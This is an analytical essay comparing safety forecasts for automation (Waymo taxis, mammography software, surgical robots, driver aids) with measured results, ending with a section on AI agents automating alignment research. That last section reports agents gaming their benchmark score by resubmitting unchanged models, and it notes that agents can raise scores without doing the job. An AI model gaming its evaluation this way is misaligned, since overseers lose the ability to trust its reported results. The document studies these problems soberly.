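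Only Waymo has published its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates. Cruise, a General Motors company, was involved in 50 of the crashes IIHS judged reportable. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A company with a bad record has little reason to publish its mileage. The results therefore show what Waymo's system can do, and they may make driverless cars in general look much safer than they are.

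Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and it is the right comparison if driverless taxis replace a cross-section of all driving. If they mainly replace sober professional drivers, the benefit is smaller, but there are no public data on how often taxi and ride-hailing drivers crash.

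Waymo's results are better than the forecast of one third but fall short of "nearly all." The comparison is rough because IIHS assumed that every car would be self-driving, while human drivers still run into Waymo's taxis. Still, the result fits the warning from 2020. Waymo programs its cars to keep to the speed limit, so they avoid some of the risky decisions that IIHS assumed a humanlike machine would copy.

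The taxis may also increase total driving. Waymo's cars have 18 percent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so the service adds crashes if it drives more than about 5.5 miles for every human-driven mile it replaces. It seems unlikely to drive that much, though a taxi ride that replaces a bus trip replaces hardly any human driving, and miles driven without passengers count too. Waymo argues that it could increase total crashes only by raising all driving by more than 80 percent, but its arithmetic is wrong.

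### What the miles cannot show about deaths

The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police recorded it that way in their report, and lists it as unknown if it can't get the report. Three more serious crashes among the unknowns would lower the reduction to 90 percent.

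Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference. Suppose human drivers on these streets are involved in 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about four in 271 million. If Waymo had two over that distance, the result would be compatible with a fatal crash rate anywhere from 94 percent lower than the human rate to nearly 80 percent higher.

A death in a crash involving a driverless taxi may be weak evidence about how the taxi drove. In August 2026, according to police, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). A count of fatal crashes regardless of fault would include his death.

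Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. NHTSA's 1996 estimate for rear-end crash warnings also came from simulation, and it overstated the benefit by nearly a factor of two.

### Recalls and investigations

Waymo's failures look different from a human driver's, and many have not led to a crash. In late 2025 its cars began stopping for school buses and then driving on while the red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had long had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the software began to classify the cars as blocking the school bus.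 The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

A new fault in one software release had reached the whole fleet within weeks, whereas one person's misunderstanding of the rule about school buses doesn't spread to other drivers. In sharing faults, driverless cars resemble automated traders, which can all react to the same signal at once.

Waymo finished installing a correction in November 2025, but its vehicles kept committing school bus safety violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the correction had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA has also been investigating a January 2026 collision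 in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

A similar sequence followed on freeways, which Waymo's crash comparison excludes. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones, either by failing to recognize the zone or by giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In November three Waymos drove into a closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. On November 11 California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then left freeways in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

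By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already corrected. The other followed 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes since October 1, none of which involved a collision or injury. Waymo had no permanent fix for that problem and was keeping its cars off freeways. An earlier recall, in May, was for cars that slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

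This behavior doesn't contradict the crash figures, which would include any injuries it caused on city streets. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and the recall report does not compare the rates. But a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people at once, and a record of city driving is almost no help in estimating how often that will happen.

### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2015

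An earlier round of automation in breast screening began in 1998, when the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms, the X-ray images used to look for breast cancer. Radiologists still made every decision. They read the images first and then switched on the software, which marked suspicious spots for a second look.

The forecast came from tests on old images. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, collected earlier mammograms of women who later turned out to have cancer. In 115 cases, a panel of radiologists decided the first reader should have called the woman back. The software marked 77 percent of those cancers, which suggested it could prevent about three-quarters of such misses, but only if radiologists acted on every correct mark and were not distracted by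 the wrong ones.

Wrong marks far outnumber correct ones in screening because few women have cancer. If the software puts two marks on each woman's images, a radiologist who screens 1,000 women sees 2,000 marks, but perhaps five of the women have cancer. Radiologists learn to dismiss almost all the marks, sometimes including correct ones.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 American clinics, seven of which adopted the detection software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered about 626,000 mammograms from a later period. In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared.

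| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton, sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% (could be chance) |
| Fenton, specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman, sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Lehman, specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Lehman, cancers found per 1,000 screens | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The fall in specificity in the Fenton study means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, and the number of biopsies rose by about a fifth. The Lehman study found no such increase in false alarms, but it also found no benefit. It used digital images from 2003 to 2009, when the software was familiar, so early versions and radiologists new to the software are a much weaker explanation for its results than for Fenton's.

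Neither study assigned the software at random, so the clinics that used it may have differed in other ways. Lehman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by looking at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3 percent with the software and 89.6 percent without it, possibly because they took an unmarked image as a sign that there was no cancer. By then most American clinics used the software, and it cost more than $400 million a year.

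### The MASAI trial

The older systems relied mostly on features that programmers had chosen, whereas newer software learns what cancer looks like from large collections of mammograms. In 2021 and 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without this newer kind of AI.

In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which led the trial.

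Early results showed that AI-supported screening found more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. They did not show whether the extra cancers mattered, since screening also finds some slow-growing tumors that would never have harmed the woman. A better test is the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew quickly after screening.

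| | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12 percent. That is the central estimate, but the 95 percent range runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The trial's actual aim was to show that AI was not worse by more than 20 percent, and it narrowly did. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes the result more accurately.

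The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, with a p-value of 0.031 according to the medical reference service epocrates, but it is easy to misread. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance differences between the groups, most of the other 65 cancers found at screening were either ones the next screening would have caught or tumors that would never have caused trouble. Catching a cancer one screening earlier may help, but finding a harmless tumor leads to needless treatment. Later screening rounds should show how many there were of each.

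The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI can take over a large part of the reading without making screening noticeably less safe. It gives weaker evidence that AI makes screening safer, and none yet that it saves lives. It tested only one system, in one country, with experienced radiologists.

### Why the second attempt went better

Better software is probably an important part of the explanation. Radiologists in the MASAI trial saw many more correct marks for each false one, so the marks deserved more attention.

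The workflow also changed. Computer-aided detection gave an American radiologist, usually working alone, an extra task on every examination. MASAI used its software to direct a second radiologist to the examinations where another reading would be most useful. The older software had failed as an extra check for one reader, but in a British trial it did nearly as well as a second reader, which suggests that workflow matters even with the old technology. In that trial, *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2008), one radiologist with the older software and two radiologists without it read the same mammograms from about 28,000 women. The single reader found 198 of 227 cancers and the pair found 199, although the single reader called back slightly more women.

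The biggest difference between the two systems was how they were tested. Regulators approved the older one based on what it could mark in old images, and the large studies of its use in actual screening came years after clinics had bought it. MASAI randomly assigned women in an ordinary screening program and measured what happened to them, before most of the world had adopted the newer method. A similar trial of the older system in 1998 would probably have shown little benefit for American clinics.

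### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

MASAI did not test whether using AI makes radiologists worse at reading mammograms without it. A Polish study raised the possibility of a similar loss of skill in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems scan the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. In pooled randomized trials, they raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from about 36 percent to about 44 percent.

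Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the doctors had AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
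| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent range of 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who get used to the boxes search less carefully without them.

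Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, objected that the centers had also become much busier. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over more than 2,000 examinations. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result.

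The last row of the table gives some support to this objection. Detection with AI was lower than it had been without AI a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. If AI helped as much as it did in the trials and nothing else had changed, the doctors would have had to lose a great deal of skill in weeks. A heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas would lower both later rates.

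The study is a reason to take loss of skill seriously, but it does not establish that doctors lose skill by using AI. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then comparing how both groups perform unaided. Even if doctors do lose skill, this might not harm patients as long as AI is always available, just as pilots' weaker navigation skills matter mainly when the flight computer fails.

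### Military targeting

Some forecasts about AI and safety have no measured outcome. In *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks, the United States argued that automated systems could reduce civilian casualties by helping commanders identify targets and notice civilians nearby, but it did not estimate by how much.

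The information made public since then is disputed. Yuval Abraham (2024), writing in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, reported claims by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and was wrong about 10 percent of the time, and that officers often spent around 20 seconds checking a name. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

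Even with an agreed error rate, such a system's effect on civilian deaths would also depend on how many bystanders commanders are willing to put at risk and how many strikes they order. If AI cut deaths per strike from two to one but let an army carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths would rise from 200 to 300.

A fair test of whether AI makes military strikes more precise would need a record of who died in each strike and whether AI helped select the target, along with results from comparable strikes made without AI. Armies keep most of this information secret, and the two sides in a war often disagree about which of the dead were civilians. Outsiders therefore have no record they can use to check a military's claim that AI has made its strikes more precise, unlike Waymo's critics, who can look up its crash reports.

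## What base rate the record gives, and how it applies to AI claims

Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the first cancer-detection software found no extra cancers. Both came with confident forecasts. The share of such forecasts that came true is a starting point for judging the next one, but that share depends on what counts as a case and what counts as coming true.

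### Eighteen cases

A case belongs in the table below if somebody said, before wide use, that automating a task would make it safer or at least no more dangerous, and if a trial or ordinary use has since produced a record of harm. That leaves out the third brake light and reflective tape, which are not automation. It also leaves out military targeting, AI navigation in sinus surgery and AI in colonoscopy, because nobody has measured their effect on harm. The other rules are:

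- Total harm "fell" if the best evidence shows less harm overall, or if the device cut its target harm and nobody has found an offsetting rise elsewhere.
- "New harm" means injuries, deaths or large losses from a kind of failure that the old way of doing the task did not have.
- "Certainty" is a judgment of how well the evidence supports the entry for total harm.

| Case and target harm | Forecast, and what it rested on | Measured effect | Total harm | New harm | Certainty |
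|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner cockpits: crew-error crashes | Fewer, no number; engineering argument | Accident rates fell steeply, automation's share unknown | Fell | Yes, mode errors | Medium |
| Terrain warning: flying into the ground | Fewer, no number; American studies | Over 80% fewer | Fell | None shown | High |
| Glass cockpits in light aircraft: all accidents | Fewer, no number; engineering argument | No gain by 2008, better figures later | Unclear | New faults, no known injuries | Low |
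| MCAS on the 737 MAX: loss of control at steep angles | Pilots would counter a false activation in about 4 seconds; simulator tests | Benefit never measured | Rose | Yes, 346 deaths | High |
| ABS: severe crashes | 10–15% fewer; old crash records | 6% fewer crashes, deaths unchanged | Fell | Yes, cars leaving the road | High |
| ESC: single-vehicle crashes | 34% fewer for cars; early crash records | 38% fewer fatal ones | Fell | None shown | High |
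| Portfolio insurance: losses in a falling market | Small losses; computer models | Users could make only a fraction of the sales required | Probably rose | Yes, mass automatic selling | Low |
| Automated trading: trading errors | Fewer, no number; engineering argument | Nobody has counted | Unclear | Yes, $460 million lost in 45 minutes | Low |
| Surgical robot, rectal cancer: conversions | Half as many; planners' assumption | 47% fewer in pooled trials | Fell with expert surgeons | Yes, broken instruments | Medium |
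| Surgical robot, gallbladder: complications | Fewer, no number; engineering argument | About twice as many bile duct injuries | Not lower | Yes, broken instruments | Medium |
| Collision warning: rear-end crashes | 48% fewer; simulation | 27% fewer | Fell | None shown | Medium |
| AEB: rear-end crashes | Fewer, upper limits only; crash counts | 49% fewer | Fell | None shown | High |
| Pedestrian braking: pedestrian deaths | Up to 24% fewer fatal crashes; modeling | 10% fewer serious or fatal crashes | Fell | None shown | Medium |
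| Lane systems: lane departures | 11% fewer; early crash records | 2% fewer with a warning, 5% with steering added | Fell slightly | None shown | Low |
| Partial driving automation: airbag crashes | 40% fewer; faulty mileage data | No benefit shown | Unclear | Yes, deaths when drivers stopped watching | Low |
| Waymo's taxis: injury crashes | From a third to nearly all; survey of crash causes | 82% fewer per mile | Fell | New faults, no known injuries | High |
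| Older detection software: missed cancers | Up to 77% fewer; old images | No more cancers found | Unchanged | None shown | Medium |
| AI-supported breast screening: missed cancers | About as few as with two readers; trial plan | 12% fewer, could be chance | Unclear | None shown | Low |

Total harm fell in 10 of the 18 cases and did not fall in 4. Whether it fell in the other 4 is unclear, so the share of successes is between 56 and 78 percent.

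New harm appeared in 8 cases. In 2 others, the machine failed in new ways but is not known to have injured anyone. Total harm still fell in 3 of the 8 cases with new harm (airliner cockpits, ABS and rectal surgery), compared with 6 of the 8 cases without it.

Other reasonable rules give different counts.

| Counting rule | Harm fell | Did not fall | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each device is a case | 10 | 4 | 4 |
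| High-certainty cases only | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of seven fields is a case | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| The same, with everything on the road as one field | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Deaths only, without the two trading cases | 3 | 2 | 11 |

The seven fields are aviation, brakes and stability control, driver assistance, driverless taxis, trading, surgery and cancer screening. Grouping devices by field hides failures, because a field can do well overall even when one of its devices did badly. If only deaths are counted, the successes are airliner cockpits, terrain warnings and electronic stability control. Most of the other devices may well save lives, but deaths are too rare to show an effect, or researchers have counted them together with serious injuries.

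Automation has usually reduced harm where the result is clear, in 10 of 14 cases. A percentage would suggest more precision than 18 hand-picked cases can give. Even if the 14 clear cases were a random sample, 10 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42 to 92 percent.

### How close the numbers came

Only eight forecasts gave a percentage that can be compared with a matching measurement. A forecast counts here as having come true if the measured reduction was at least three-quarters of the predicted one.

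| Forecast | Measured effect ÷ forecast effect |
|---|---|
| ESC | 1.12 |
| Surgical robot, rectal cancer | 0.94 |
| Waymo's taxis, against the 94 percent claim | 0.87 |
| Rear-end collision warning | 0.56 |
| ABS, against the middle of its range | 0.48 |
| Pedestrian braking | 0.42 |
| Lane departure warning | 0.18 |
| Older detection software | 0 |

Three of the eight forecasts came true, and the median ratio is 0.52. Comparing Waymo's taxis with the insurers' forecast of one third would raise the taxis' ratio to 2.5 without changing the median. The surgical robot forecast would be a miss if scored by the number of conversions avoided, which would leave two successes out of eight.

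This list omits the 40 percent claim for Tesla's Autosteer because nobody has soundly measured the effect in the same cars, and the studies of other makes are too imprecise to rule out a benefit that large.

### Forecasts for other safety rules

Eight forecasts are very few, so it helps to look at a wider class. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews US federal rules for the White House. Its *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) compared forecasts with later measurements for 47 rules issued between 1975 and 1996, and counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25 percent of it.

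For 8 of the rules, nobody had measured the benefits afterwards. Among the other 39, the forecast of benefits was accurate for 18, too high for 19 and too low for 2. But 12 of the accurate forecasts were for pesticide bans, where the benefit was counted as the amount of pesticide removed, so a ban that stayed in force was bound to achieve the forecast benefit. Without the 13 pesticide bans, 6 forecasts were accurate, 18 too high and 2 too low. The benefits therefore matched or exceeded the forecast for 8 of 26 rules, or 31 percent, close to the three in eight for automation.

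The errors were worst for workplace safety rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration was too optimistic about 11 of the 12 rules whose benefits had been measured, and three of them, including one on logging, appeared to have no benefit. OMB judged NHTSA to have the best record of any agency, but NHTSA's forecasts were too high for five of its eight rules, including the third brake light by a factor of 8 and driver airbags by a factor of 2.5. Rear shoulder belts did about as well as forecast, and reflective tape and side-impact protection in light trucks did at least twice as well. The median measured benefit for the eight rules was about half the forecast, much the same as for the automated devices.

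OMB's explanation is that organizations tend to produce information that favors what they want to do. That fits the overall pattern, though an agency that only wanted to promote its rules would not have understated the tape's benefits. A forecast can also be too high without changing the decision. NHTSA overstated the lifesaving effect of airbags by a factor of three or more, but airbags were still a relatively good investment.

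The sample is weak. It covers fewer than a tenth of the major rules of the period, and OMB could not tell why researchers had picked those rules. Some agencies may also have meant their figures as upper limits. Hahn, Litan and Malik, commenting on a draft, told OMB that measurements made after the fact also have shortcomings. Such measurements depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, which *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* calls the most demanding part of the work.

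That paper belongs to a later series of reviews by the research group Resources for the Future, which had better results. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 10 of 22 forecasts of benefits were too high by at least 25 percent, 6 were about right and 6 were too low, so 55 percent came true or were exceeded. Forecasts of safety benefits therefore seem to come true between a third and a half of the time, and misses are more often too high than too low.

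### How cases get into the record

MCAS is in the table because it killed 346 people. Flight software that worked as intended would not have become famous enough to include. The same is true of portfolio insurance and, to some extent, automated trading. Without those three, harm fell in 10 of the 15 remaining cases and did not fall in only 2.

Other kinds of selection make automation look better than it is. Companies withdraw devices that disappoint, often before anyone has measured them, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Suppose 100 devices reach the market and 50 reduce harm. If researchers evaluate 80 percent of the ones that work and 20 percent of the rest, they will publish 40 successes and 10 failures. The published success rate will be 80 percent, while the true rate is 50 percent.

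Researchers also lose interest in successes. NHTSA kept studying the third brake light for a decade, which is the only reason anyone knows that its effect faded. If the agency had stopped after its first evaluation, which used crashes from the summer of 1986, the recorded reduction would be 15 percent instead of 4.3 percent.

Choosing devices by their forecasts also produces disappointment, even when the forecasters are honest. Devices with high estimates are the ones that people adopt, and a high estimate is more likely to contain a lucky error. If the errors are random, the size of the correction is:

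expected effect = average effect + r × (claimed effect − average effect)

Here r is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between devices. Suppose a type of device reduces harm by 20 percent on average, and half of the variation in estimates is noise, so r is 0.5. The expected reduction for a device with an estimate of 40 percent is then 20 + 0.5 × (40 − 20), or 30 percent. This is the same regression to the mean that occurs at dangerous junctions. It may explain a good part of the gap between forecasts and results, even if forecasters are not wishful and drivers do not become more reckless.

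### What separated good forecasts from bad ones

| Feature | Harm fell with it | Harm fell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only in the moment of danger | 7 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| Works without a person responding or supervising | 4 of 6 | 6 of 12 |
| One fault or signal can affect many users at once | 1 of 4 | 9 of 14 |

The clearest difference is between devices that step in briefly, such as ESC, and those that do part of the task all the time. Of the eight brief devices, only MCAS failed to reduce harm. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about once in 40 tries, but that figure overstates the evidence, because six of the eight are in cars and anyone who tests several features will probably find one that looks important. Forecasters were much better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Of the five brief devices with a numerical forecast, only ESC came close to it.

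The need for human supervision makes less difference in the count than Bainbridge's argument would suggest. Comparing collision warnings with automatic braking is more informative, because they address the same crashes in similar cars. Warnings reduced those crashes by 27 percent, and automatic braking, which doesn't wait for the driver to react, reduced them by 50 percent.

Shared failures look bad in the table, but two of the four cases, portfolio insurance and MCAS, were included because of a disaster. The better reason to worry about shared failures is that a few good years provide little evidence about a bad one.

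All four numerical forecasts based on models, simulations or old records were too high, while those based on early use had a mixed record. The early-use forecast for ESC came true, but the one for lane warnings did not. Results were also split for the two devices that are not automation, with the forecast for reflective tape coming true and the one for the third brake light failing. Both the brake light and the lane warning relied on drivers responding to a signal that soon became routine. That may be why their early results didn't last, but this is an after-the-fact explanation of only two cases.

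The record cannot show whether independent forecasters do better than sellers, because sellers rarely gave numbers. Regulators and researchers made most of the numerical forecasts, some of which were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The insurers' institute overestimated how much lane warnings would improve safety and greatly underestimated how much driverless cars would.

### Does AI belong in this class?

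Most of the failed forecasts were wrong for reasons unrelated to how the machine worked. Users switched it off or stopped paying attention, the harm it was meant to prevent was smaller than it looked, or the old method improved in the meantime. All of these can happen with an AI product. The results for Waymo's taxis and AI-supported screening also fall well within the range of the other cases.

There are good arguments against including AI. An anti-lock brake from 1993 worked much the same way in 2007, but an AI product can change several times a year, so a careful trial may describe a version that nobody uses any more. The newer version may be much better, in which case the record is too pessimistic, or it may contain a new fault, like the software release that sent Waymo's cars past school buses. A general-purpose model is used for so many tasks that nobody can specify the target harm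 in advance. Unlike a brake, an AI agent with a score to maximize may also find a way to raise the score without doing the job.

How well the record applies to an AI system depends mostly on whether someone can count the harm. If the system does a limited job and its failures show up as crashes, injuries or missed tumors, the record's base rate is a reasonable starting point, and a developer who expects to do better should explain why. For open-ended work whose quality is a matter of opinion, the record can help people decide what to ask, but it doesn't provide a usable base rate.

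### Shrinking a claim of 40 percent

Suppose a company claims that its new system will reduce a certain kind of accident by 40 percent. A region has 2,500 injuries a year, and 1,000 of them come from accidents of that kind. Multiplying the claimed 40 percent by the median ratio of 0.52 gives a reduction of about 21 percent in those accidents.

| Step | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The claim: 40% of 1,000 injuries | 400 | – |
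| Multiplied by the ratio of measured to forecast effect | 208 | 73 to 376 |
| Half of users have the system | 104 | 36 to 188 |
| The system causes 20 injuries of a new kind | 84 | 16 to 168 |

The system would then prevent about 3 percent of all injuries. The range runs from the second-lowest ratio, 0.18, to the second-highest, 0.94. If the eight cases had been chosen at random, a range built this way would contain the true median 93 percent of the time. They were not, and the result for any single device can fall outside the range, as two of the eight did.

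The claim needs no further reduction for people who switch the system off, because the measured effects come mostly from ordinary use, which already includes those people.

Better knowledge of the device should change the discount. If the 40 percent claim rests only on simulations or old records, it should be multiplied by 0.45, the median of the four ratios for claims of that kind, which gives 18 percent. If the 40 percent comes from a large randomized trial in ordinary use, most of the discount should be removed, because the trial has already measured what the discount is used to estimate.

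### A clinical assistant with a doctor signing off

A hypothetical AI assistant suggests changes to prescriptions, and a doctor has to approve each one. Working alone, doctors make 100 harmful errors in 10,000 prescriptions, and the seller claims that the assistant will prevent 40 of them. The assistant also makes 50 harmful suggestions, some of which the doctor catches. The table gives the net number of errors prevented.

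| Share of bad suggestions the doctor catches | If the claim is right | If the claim shrinks to 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 16 |
| 60% | 20 | 1 |
| 30% | 5 | −14 |

The seller's figure matters less than how often the doctor catches the assistant's mistakes, which is easier to assume than to measure. Boeing and the FAA made a similar assumption about pilots and were badly wrong. As the assistant improves, doctors see fewer bad suggestions and find it harder to stay alert for the next one. Radiologists using the older detection software had the opposite problem of too many false marks.

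This assistant works continuously, needs supervision and could repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. That puts it in the weaker group on all three features, so 21 percent is probably a generous starting estimate until there is a trial.

Such a trial should randomly assign doctors to work with or without the assistant and count harm to patients, not just accepted suggestions, because doctors may accept bad ones. It should also test how well the doctors prescribe unaided after a year. The Swedish screening trial suggests another option, which is to use the software to decide which cases need a second doctor instead of asking one doctor to check everything it produces.

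### AI agents doing safety research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI companies hope to hand much of this research to AI agents, and *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls this plan the labs' main alignment strategy. The plan implies a forecast that automated research will make later AI systems less dangerous, but nobody has quantified it.

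The best evidence so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures of small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score based on several benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of the progress on each benchmark, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. A separate check rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

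The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues had also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal because the researchers had up to eight hours each but could not test an idea and revise it.

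The winning score is also the best of about 150, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of 3 points in their scores, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by also testing the models in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, without using those results to choose a method. The models behaved better in these conversations too, for almost every failure.

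That is much stronger than a typical laboratory forecast, but it is still a laboratory result, and such results may not hold outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents worked on training a strong model with help from only a weak one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance, while two human researchers closed 23 percent. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it sold to customers, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one method with a simple measure, so the failure may not be typical.

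The August study came closer to success at that scale. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent in 60 hours. The released version scored 72 percent after full alignment training. Anthropic says the new method is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. But the score covers only ten failures, and the agents had been optimizing that same score. Nobody has tested whether the gains last through further training on other tasks, or whether they reduce harm to users.

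Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from this cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to hide it, and the count leaves out any cheating that went undetected.

The agents' success also depended on having a number to improve. Much of safety research, such as deciding which future danger deserves attention, has no such number. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgment with 92 pairs of research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers in 60 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Another human researcher would agree with them in an estimated 77 percent. Each model's score has a margin of about 10 points, so even the best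 score was barely distinguishable from guessing.

People also found the task hard. Researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs that drew strong opinions and had clearly different scores, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts on the easier choices and cannot show whether the experts were right.

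*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that agents cannot yet take over AI research in general either.

frmsaul suggests giving agents the tasks with a checkable number and leaving people to decide what to measure. This is sensible, but it makes the whole effort depend on people choosing the right measures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, in Chen and colleagues' summary, that agents become dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because their mistakes can slip past flawed human judgment. A benchmark is of no use against a failure that nobody has thought of.

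For failures that developers can already measure, the record suggests a real improvement, but a smaller one than the benchmarks indicate. It gives no base rate for failures they can't yet measure, because none of the 18 cases involved a harm that nobody knew how to count. A developer could learn more by training some copies of a model with the agents' methods and others in the usual way, then comparing how often each group causes trouble in ordinary use. The comparison would have to include kinds of trouble that were not on the agents' list.
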